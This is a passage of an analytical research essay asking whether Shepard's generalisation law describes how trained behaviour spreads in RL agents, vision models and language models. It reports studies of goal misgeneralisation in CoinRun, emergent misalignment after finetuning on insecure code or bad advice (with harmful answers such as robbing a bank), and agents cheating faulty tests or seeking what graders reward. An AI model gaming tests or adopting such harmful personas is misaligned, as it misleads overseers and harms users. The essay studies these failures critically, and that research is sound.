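Dsouza attributes the different results to whether a feature is neutral, meaning that it can vary without changing what the task requires or how hard it is. A green box is no harder to pick up than a red one. But a long pole reacts differently from a short one to the same push, so the agent needs different actions. Some angles hide part of the key, which may make it harder to learn at those angles. Dsouza tried to make the landing pad's position neutral by flattening the ground, but some asymmetry remained. Dsouza suspected that a bias in the simulated turbulence caused it, but could not find one.

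An agent's score can fall for two different reasons. An agent that fetches red boxes but walks past a green one has not extended its response to the new box. An agent that has learned to balance a short pole and then drops a long one may have made the same pushes it learned, but they no longer work. If so, it has generalised in the psychologists' sense, because it treated the new pole like the old one. Guttman and Kalish avoided this problem because a pigeon can peck a yellow disc as easily as a green one. A curve over pole lengths is a useful measure of how well an old skill works on a new task, but it isn't a generalisation gradient.

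A feature can also be neutral in one task but not in another. Dsouza points out that generalisation across size and orientation did follow the law in people and animals. In the experiments with circles, size only signalled which response to give, whereas the length of a pole affects the physics of balancing it.

If a researcher calls a feature neutral because its gradient turned out to be exponential, no result can count against the law. A better check is to train new agents at each value of the feature and compare how quickly they learn and how well they finally perform. Saturation might fail this check, since a box without colour may be harder to pick out against a plain wall.

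The explanation of the pole results needs the same check. Dsouza suggests that agents typically generalise better from complex environments to simpler ones, which would make the long pole the harder task. But a long pole topples more slowly, and most people find a broom easier to balance on one hand than a pencil. The asymmetry is also the reverse of the one Kosaki and Pearce found in rats. Asymmetry alone cannot explain why the pole lengths gave no exponential curve on the map, because Shepard's formula removes asymmetry.

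### Rewards in place of responses

Shepard's formula requires the probability of a response, but Dsouza used mean reward instead. In CartPole, the reward grows with the time the pole stays up, so it isn't a probability. In the grids, mean reward is closer to a probability, but a wandering agent will sometimes reach the tile by accident, particularly on a small grid. In the hallway, the box is always at the far end, so an agent may learn to go there and pick up whatever it finds. These successes raise the tail of the curve, although they have nothing to do with hue.

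The circularity objection to Shepard's law also applies here, because Dsouza built the map from the same rewards that the curve was then meant to describe. The objection is stronger here than against the large sets of photographs, since nine hues form only 36 pairs. With agents, unlike animals, a tester can get around the problem by recording the activity inside the network and calculating distances from that.

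Averaging over five seeds can also produce a gradual decline that no single agent shows. Suppose that each of five agents fetches every box up to a certain hue and none beyond it, and that their limits are one, one, two, three and five steps from red. On average they fetch 100% of the boxes at one step, 60% at two, 40% at three, 20% at four and five, and none at six. Plotting each agent separately would reveal the abrupt limits without further tests.

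Dsouza presents the work as a proof of concept and suggests improvements such as more stimuli and statistical tests of the fit. The motive for continuing is that, if agents do obey the law, researchers might be able to use findings about peak shift and avoidance learning (how animals learn to avoid harm) to shape an agent's behaviour. Dsouza also hopes for guarantees similar to scaling laws, the regularities that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training. Benchmarks often describe their levels only as easy or hard, while a gradient could show how far apart two levels are and what performance to expect.

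*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pursues a similar aim without Shepard's law. It defines the generalisation gap as the difference between an agent's average reward on its training task and on a new task. The method assumes that this gap grows linearly with the difference between the tasks, and uses the resulting estimates to choose the next training task. The assumption is crude, but a mistake only wastes some training time. A developer who wanted to guarantee performance on a new task would need much stronger evidence for this assumption, and would have to know how badly the worst agent might perform as well as the average.

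### A coin at the end of the level

An agent can also earn reward while pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when such an agent fails in a new situation because it uses the abilities it has kept to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from failure through a loss of ability, as when an agent gets stuck.

The researchers' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and nothing else earned a reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

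In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59% of them, but this is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. A simple program that moved at random right, up-right or down-right got the coin in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers suggest that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

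Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour somewhat. A tester who plotted success against the coin's position without a baseline could not separate that influence from luck.

Even with a baseline, it is unclear what the agent has learned instead. An agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the wall or just moving right. An agent trained by PPO has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and that the coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the wall permeable, the character ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases, although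 the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. The actor and critic had generalised differently, so a gradient measured from the critic would not have predicted the actor's behaviour.

More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues' agents needed more variety in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. They kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

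Agents can also learn to pursue a means as though it were the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest opened used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The number of chests opened would barely reflect this detour.

One remedy is to score each possible goal separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the reward agents earned on the intended goal and the reward they would have earned on a suspected substitute, in levels where the two goals conflict. One score rose as the other fell, which suggests that agents with low scores on the intended goal had not simply become incompetent. The researchers also checked performance in levels where the goals did not conflict. For the hallway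 agent, an equivalent test would place a red box near the entrance and a green one at the far end.

### Choosing between two objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used such choices in a much larger experiment. They trained 298 agents by PPO to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents then learned to reach a second object, and some trained with a distracting object that gave no reward. The test used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither, which helps to distinguish a change of goal from a failure to pursue anything.

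Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object for each agent, as in chess ratings. The scores predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But the influence of each feature depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. A general preference for shape is therefore an unreliable summary of these agents, as a general preference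 for colour was of the earlier ones.

Agents also went on valuing features of their first goal after learning a second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent that had already learned to pursue another red object learned little about the shape of a red cross. Psychologists call this blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a sound added to the light, because it already expects the food. Brown and Young compare their results with the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which extends the learning rule in Yu and colleagues' model to several cues. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, learning depends on the difference between the reward and what all the cues together predict.

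They then built a model of their own to predict an agent's choices from its training. It estimates how similar the features are for these agents and simulates how training changes the value of each feature. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, the share of a training object's value that passes to another object is

(similarity of the two objects) / (similarity of the training object to itself).

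With the fitted similarities, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%. Training on a red diamond gives a red cross 42% of the red diamond's value. The similarity between the red cross and the red diamond is 3.66 in both directions, but the red cross's similarity to itself is 12.57 and the red diamond's is 8.72, so a symmetrical measure of similarity produces asymmetrical generalisation, much as in Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory.

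When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted agents with two stages with about half the error of a uniform guess. This is stronger evidence of predictive ability than a close fit to one set of data. However, each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same architecture in the same kind of maze. The colours and shapes were also separate categories rather than graded steps, so the experiment cannot show whether generalisation falls exponentially, linearly or in some other way.

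### Human judgments and distances in vision models

Vision models can provide distances between pictures without measuring responses. A model produces an embedding for each picture, a long list of numbers taken from inside the network, and the distance between two embeddings indicates how differently the model represents the two pictures. Carstensen and colleagues compared these distances with human similarity ratings for six sets of 120 pictures. They used 24 models with various architectures and training. Some had learned to name objects, some to match pictures with text, and others to find structure in unlabelled pictures.

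The researchers took embeddings from each model's last hidden layer and calculated the cosine distance between them, a standard measure based on the angle between two embeddings. They paired each distance with people's average rating of the same two pictures. Because very similar pairs were rare, they also divided the distances into 100 bands and averaged the ratings in each. They repeatedly fitted four curves to part of these data and tested them on the rest.

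| Curve | Variation in banded ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 68% |
| Exponential | 82% |
| Quadratic | 84% |
| Gaussian | 85% |

The quadratic curve was convex in over 83% of cases, but the Gaussian, which has a rounded top, fitted best. Carstensen and colleagues count both exponential and Gaussian curves as support for Shepard's law. Their conclusion that the models follow the law is therefore not evidence for the exponential formula, which a tester would use for prediction, over the Gaussian.

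They also compared the model distances with distances on maps made from the human ratings, as Marjieh and colleagues had done for three of the sets. Model distances explained about 87% of the variation in the human-derived distances, against 8% for a simple comparison of pixels. Both figures describe averages within bands, which hide much of the scatter between individual pairs, so a model that does well on this measure may still be inaccurate for many pairs.

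These results relate human judgments to model distances, so they do not measure how the models themselves generalise. In every gradient, people gave the ratings that fall with distance, and no model was trained to respond to one picture and then tested on another. A model's responses could follow a quite different curve, because an output layer can give nearly all its weight to a few of the numbers in an embedding, while cosine distance uses all of them. To measure a model's own gradient, a researcher would have to train it to respond to one picture of a giraffe, for example, and then record its responses to other pictures.

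The distances are still useful as an approximate map of human psychological space. *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025) extended the comparison to 26 models and examined different layers of one network. Curved gradients fit clearly better than straight lines only in that network's last four hidden layers, so a tester who takes distances from inside an agent must choose the layer carefully. Models trained to match pictures with language produced some of the most human-like curves, but embeddings of the pictures' category names alone gave a weaker fit.

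The model distances worked worst for very similar pictures. People rated such pairs as more similar than the fitted curve predicted, and two photographs of giraffes could be further apart in a model's space than on the human map. Carstensen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the models, but some of the effect may come from how they grouped the errors. Suppose three pairs at the same model distance have ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A curve through their average predicts 0.5 for all three, so the highest-rated pair is bound to seem more similar to people than the curve predicts. Grouping errors by rating picks out such pairs, and grouping them by model distance would avoid this.

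### A network's own responses

In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) measured a network's own output. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to sort pictures of animals into 15 categories, such as frogs and bears. Each category has an output unit whose activation rises as the network detects more evidence for that category. They reduced the 15 activations to a three-dimensional map and plotted each category's activation against distance from a central point.

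When Rustom and colleagues used the average position of a category's pictures as the centre, the points split into a rising branch and a falling one. They then searched the map for centres that would give a steadily falling curve, and with those centres activation fell in roughly a straight line. For a network trained only on clear pictures, camouflaged animals lay along the same line, mostly towards its lower end. They conclude that networks, like animals, have gradients that fall with distance, but that the shape of the fall differs.

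Neither conclusion is secure. The search was bound to favour falling curves, and the positions on the map came from the same activations as the responses. At least when the map is made by a linear method, activation changes at an almost constant rate along any straight path across it, so a straight gradient is unsurprising.

Using activation as the response also affects the gradient's shape. A network of this kind normally converts its activations into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of these powers. Suppose the network starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of one category, and that category's activation falls by 1 at each step while the others stay the same.

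| Steps from the centre | Activation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 1.47 | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.07 | 7% |

The activation falls linearly, the odds fall exponentially, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Shepard's formula uses probabilities, so a linear fall in activation is not in itself evidence against his law.

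## How far trained behaviour spreads in language models

Researchers who test pigeons or vision models can start from a physical scale, such as wavelength or pixel values, but sentences have no such scale. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" have opposite meanings but differ by only two letters, while "how do I get rich quickly?" and "what's the fastest way to make a fortune?" ask the same thing and share no words. A tester could measure the distance between two prompts by the words they share, by how similar people judge their meanings to be, by embeddings from a separate model, or by the activations they produce in the model being tested. A response may weaken steadily as one of these distances grows and show no relation to another.

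### Between moondust and colour-changing food

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings from a separate model and found that predicted life satisfaction changed smoothly between pairs of invented habits. One pair was wearing only clothes made of moondust and often eating food that changes colour. The researchers generated fake research papers in which one habit raised people's life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They put the papers in the prompts of four language models, so the models' weights did not change. The models then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, the life satisfaction of people described in a real survey, with one habit added to each description. The added habit was either one of the two from the papers or one of five that lay between them, such as wearing garments that shift with emotions.

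Predictions from GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 shifted steadily across the series. LLaMA 3.3's predictions shifted less steeply and more erratically, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's did not differ significantly from those of a control group. When the researchers swapped which habit raised satisfaction, the slope reversed. Fake papers about unrelated habits produced no slope.

A separate model ordered the habits, so the result is not circular. But it reveals little about the shape of the gradient, because the papers taught two opposite examples and each prediction combines their effects. If each effect fell exponentially, losing 26% of its strength at every step, the combined effect would be 62% of its first-habit value at the second habit, 30% at the third and zero at the middle one. If each effect fell in a straight line to zero at the far end, the figures would be 67%, 33% and zero. Ordinary variation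 in the predictions could easily hide the difference.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar language rather than on understanding. The experiment does not establish this, because they did not give the papers to people, who might also guess that clothes made of stardust work much like clothes made of moondust. A second experiment gives clearer evidence of unwanted spread. The researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Its predictions for four such countries fell, as intended, but its predictions for countries elsewhere also changed.

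### Small changes of wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts from earlier studies and changed a few words in each to give it a very different meaning. Each of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

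| Change of wording | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | +3.4 → −0.5 | +3.6 → +3.7 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

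Across all 30 sentences, the rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for CENTAUR. CENTAUR is a version of Llama that its developers finetuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, so this extra training hardly narrowed the gap with people. On the original sentences, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more, so testing only those sentences would have suggested that the models judge such acts much as people do.

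Schröder and colleagues chose sentences to expose this weakness, and all four models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now. The evidence is also weaker for Llama and CENTAUR. Their ratings of the original and reworded sentences correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, against 0.54 for people, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

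The researchers conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning. An experiment on grammar seems to conflict with this. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", in active sentences only, then tested them on passive ones. Someone who has learned that snow blorked the tomato can work out that the tomato was blorked by the snow without knowing what blorking is.

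In the first experiment, white things "blorked" red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, roughly as a garage houses a car. In both experiments, people placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but all the models did reliably worse on the passives. A third experiment, given only to the models, had people blorking drinks, which fits "sip", "gulp" and many other common verbs. Several models then handled the passives at least as well as the active sentences.

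These models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers also excluded 32 of the 118 people who started, because they had not learned the active sentences well enough, so the result for people applies only to successful learners. Even so, the models' dependence on a familiar meaning is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely on wording alone.

One explanation may cover both studies. Language models learn which words occur in which contexts, and as Wilson and Frank note, words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Many opposites do too. Texts about courts and prisons may contain both "wrongfully convicted" and "rightfully convicted", so a model could represent the two phrases as close together, just as it could place a verb that links people with drinks near "sip". How far a trained behaviour spreads would then depend on how close phrases are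 in the model's own representations, which might match neither how many words the phrases share nor how similar people find their meanings.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In emergent misalignment, finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. This is the hardest case for any claim that trained behaviour fades with distance from the training examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous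 medical advice.

Two control groups help to identify the cause of the broad misalignment. One group of models learned from the same requests paired with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The first group's result rules out finetuning on code alone as the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second group did not become misaligned because nothing in its examples implied bad intentions.

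The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing each with a copy finetuned on secure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both random seeds. The effect also appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their other answers became detectably worse, so how far the behaviour spreads depends partly on when the developer stops training.

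Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that finetuning on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects can cause the same kind of misalignment as finetuning on insecure code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also caused it, but finetuning on correct advice did not. After GPT-4o had learned from incorrect advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

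*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a more fragile phenomenon. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed at first to correct the misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned.

Before plotting any of this as a gradient, a tester has to decide what counts as the same response. A pigeon gives every light the same kind of peck, but a model that has learned to write insecure code answers a question about history with praise for a dictator. The tester can compare the code with the praise only under a broad description such as "a harmful answer", and usually needs another language model to score it. A tester who counted only insecure code would find no spread to the history question.

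### Fading around the training examples

If we accept the broad description, emergent misalignment can be read in two ways. It may refute the idea that a trained response fades with distance from the training prompts, because a request for Python code has little in common with a question about making money, in either words or meaning. Or the two prompts may be close in the model's internal space, where the response fades with distance in the usual way.

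Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad training examples with good ones and found signs that the bad behaviour fades as prompts become less like the bad examples. They finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. After this training, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string.

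Even the control examples, which had a legitimate purpose, could lead to more misalignment than first appeared. GPT-4.1 models finetuned on them gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers presented each question as part of preparing materials for a class, but the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

In these comparisons, the researchers judged for themselves what resembled the training data, and such judgements are not always reliable. They also finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler and 3,000 harmless examples, all under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When they later asked the models for their name, using the answer format from the 90 answers, most rarely or never gave the name Hitler without the instruction and almost always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced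 the name at a substantial rate, although the models varied a good deal. An instruction and its opposite thus had similar effects, as with Schröder and colleagues' sentences.

### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked inside the model for a link between the training examples and the unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after finetuning on bad advice, then tested which could change GPT-4o's behaviour. They call the most effective one a toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the finetuned models' activations suppressed them. On this account, finetuning strengthens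 a type of character that the model already represents, and this character affects its answers on many subjects.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. When they strengthened a single feature in an ordinary model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched a million web documents, of the kind used in pre-training, for text that activated the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

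These experiments are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. But the researchers chose features that had changed after finetuning, so the experiments do not establish that the prompts were close before finetuning, and inferring closeness from the spread itself would be circular. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly answers this objection by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions. It does not establish whether the response weakens as prompts get further from the training examples.

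### A distance fixed in advance

To tell the two readings apart, a tester has to decide how far each prompt is from the training examples before measuring the behaviour. If harmful answers are then just as common for distant prompts as for near ones, the claim that the behaviour fades with distance is wrong for that measure of distance. If they are rarer for distant prompts, the spread to unrelated subjects is compatible with a gradient.

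Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They passed the training prompts through each model before finetuning it and averaged the activations to find a central point. They then measured the distance from that point to 822 other prompts taken from real conversations. GPT-5.4 graded the finetuned models' answers to these prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil). In all 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts nearer the central point received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before finetuning it was only −0.07, so the result is not explained by the nearer prompts getting worse answers from any model.

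This supports the idea that the behaviour fades with distance, but the correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which hides scatter, as Carstensen and colleagues' bands did. If distance explained only 5% of the variation between single prompts, averaging them in twenties could still produce a correlation of about −0.72. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, so the measured behaviour influenced the choice of layer, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For three of the four training sets, all except the insecure code, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer.

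In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before finetuning to predict a model's scores on single questions afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in those scores. However, the researchers fitted their formula to the finetuned model's scores on other questions. The method is therefore useful for extending a partial test, but a tester could not have used it before seeing any misaligned answers.

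Distance was a much worse predictor when Li and colleagues changed only the form of a prompt. They took eight of the original questions and either paraphrased them or added random tokens at the end. With added tokens, the harmfulness scores varied by about 50 to 75 points, depending on the model, though people would consider all the versions the same question. The rank correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the finetuned models' scores on other prompts predicted the changes better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but, as before, fitting it required misaligned answers. These models responded strongly to changes that should not have mattered, whereas Schröder and colleagues' models had responded too little to changes that mattered to people.

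Li and colleagues also use their distance measure to argue against the persona explanation. An instruction to be evil should affect all prompts about equally, and when they gave one to ordinary models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08. If finetuning had simply given a model an evil persona, its answers should show a similarly weak correlation, but they do not. However, the correlation with the instruction varied widely among the four models compared. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after finetuning, while for Gemma it was +0.69 and −0.84.

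Their other evidence against a single evil persona is more persuasive. They calculated a direction in Olmo's activations that distinguished misaligned answers after finetuning on bad medical advice. Removing this direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding direction from a copy finetuned on insecure code raised the share to 15.3%. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, also reduced misalignment by about half on average.

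A persona and a gradient could still coexist if prompts that more closely resemble the training examples evoke the persona more strongly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each harmful training set with a harmless control, treats the cause of the broad spread as unresolved. The best evidence so far indicates that harmful answers decline as the subject moves away from the training data, if we measure distance by the model's activations, but that this distance cannot predict the effects of rewording a prompt. Even the favourable results do not support the exponential form of Shepard's law, because they are rank correlations, which do not show the shape of the curve.

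### Cheating on the next task

A strategy an agent has learned can also carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this with programming problems that each had one wrong test, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed agents not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, while others saw an empty record. Each agent then received a second problem, with an empty record.

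When the second problem came in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen the accepted cheat and 32% among the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights did not change, so the carry-over depended on the text in the agent's context. The handover reduced how much of the earlier conversation remained in that context but did not change how different the two problems were, so a tester who measured only the difference between tasks would miss this influence.

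Vaid found no carry-over from one problem to the next in networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted". Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. All these experiments used one OpenAI model, and other models may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the results do not show whether an agent that cheats at programming would go on to cheat at bookkeeping.

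Reinforcement learning could make such a strategy last beyond one conversation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

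A simple example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training includes 10,000 rewarded attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced by 1,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but by only ten attempts if there are a thousand. A strategy of working out what the grader checks could be reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases, so it may win even if the model seldom used it at first. In the toy model, a strategy that starts out rarer needs more variety to win, and each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

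Agents in CoinRun learned to pursue the coin itself once it appeared in different places during training. In a language model, varied training could instead strengthen a tendency to pursue whatever a grader rewards. This tendency might not weaken when the subject changes, because it would depend on whether the model detects a grader. A tester who varied only the subject could therefore find a flat generalisation gradient and still not know how the model would behave on a task that did not appear to be graded.

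## The inference from a shared curve to shared laws

Suppose a tester overcomes these measurement problems and finds that an agent's responses fall exponentially with psychological distance. A developer might then reason that, since generalisation in animals follows the same curve and animals also show peak shift after training with a rewarded and an unrewarded stimulus, the agent will show peak shift too. Dsouza hoped that the law would eventually support inferences of this kind. They are attractive because anyone who had measured a single curve could draw on a century of other findings.

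The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. The conclusion can be false even when every premise is true, and the form of the argument alone gives it very little support. For example, pigeons and the agent both have exponential gradients, but nobody would infer from this that the agent, like pigeons, has feathers. *The Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher John Norton, calls this form "bare analogy" and points out that it allows too many inferences. On Norton's view, a fact about the two systems justifies an analogical inference. Bartha (2020) adds that this fact is typically a conjecture.

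In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test that separates the similarities between two systems from the causal relations within each. The resemblance between the pigeon's curve and the agent's curve is a similarity, and whatever connects the pigeon's curve to its peak shift is a causal relation. The argument needs both, and it also fails if the systems differ in a way that would break the causal connection.

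The weak point is the causal relation between the curve and peak shift. On Spence's account, two exponential gradients of equal width produce no peak shift, so an exponential curve in the agent gives no reason to expect one. Later theories explain peak shift by how an animal represents the two lights and learns from its prediction errors, and the developer has examined neither in the agent.

### An exponential average of all-or-nothing learners

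The curve itself may also have a different origin in the agents. Suppose each agent in a large group fetches every box up to some distance c from the training hue and none beyond it. The cut-off c differs between agents and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/k. The proportion of agents that fetch a box at distance d is the proportion whose cut-off lies beyond d:

g(d) = ∫_d^∞ k·e^(−kc) dc = e^(−kd).

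This is exactly Shepard's formula, although every agent in the group has a step gradient. The table compares this group with one in which every agent follows the law and makes each choice independently. In both groups, k is 0.5.

| | Every agent follows the law | Every agent has a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Average response at 1 unit | 61% | 61% |
| Average response at 2 units | 37% | 37% |
| Chance that an agent fetches a box at 1 unit ten times out of ten | 0.7% | 61% |
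| Chance that an agent that has fetched a box at 2 units also fetches one at 1 unit | 61% | 100% |

A developer who will use only one of these agents needs the last two rows, and the average gradient cannot supply them.

The groups may also respond differently to further training. Suppose the developer adds an unrewarded box one unit to one side of the training hue. An agent whose range included that box can solve the task by narrowing its range on that side. All the agents with cut-offs then still fetch the original box every time, so no other hue can be fetched more often and there is no peak shift. The argument by analogy would have led from true premises to a false prediction.

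Plotting each agent separately would reveal the steps in this example, but in general it would not show whether a shared curve reflects shared laws. An agent that drew a new cut-off at random from the same distribution on every attempt would have an exponential gradient of its own. Sims's analysis of image compression gives another way the curve can arise, and if Frank is right that the curve follows from the choice of scale, there may be very many.

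Averaging can also hide the law when it is true. Suppose every agent has an exponential gradient, but k varies between agents, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. The average response is then 1/(1 + 0.5d). At four units, this is 33%, whereas an agent with the average k would respond 14% of the time. At eight units, the figures are 20% and 2%. A tester who rejected the law because of this long tail would be wrong, because each agent's gradient is exponential.

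### What a learning curve reveals about the learner

The same difficulty arises with learning curves, which plot performance against practice. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether these curves are exponential or follow a power law, partly to find out how people learn. Novikov (2026) argues in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that the shape mainly reflects the situations a learner meets.

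In Novikov's simplest model, a learner masters a situation the first time it occurs and never forgets it. If situation k occurs with probability p_k, the chance that the next situation is still unmastered after t trials is

x(t) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^t.

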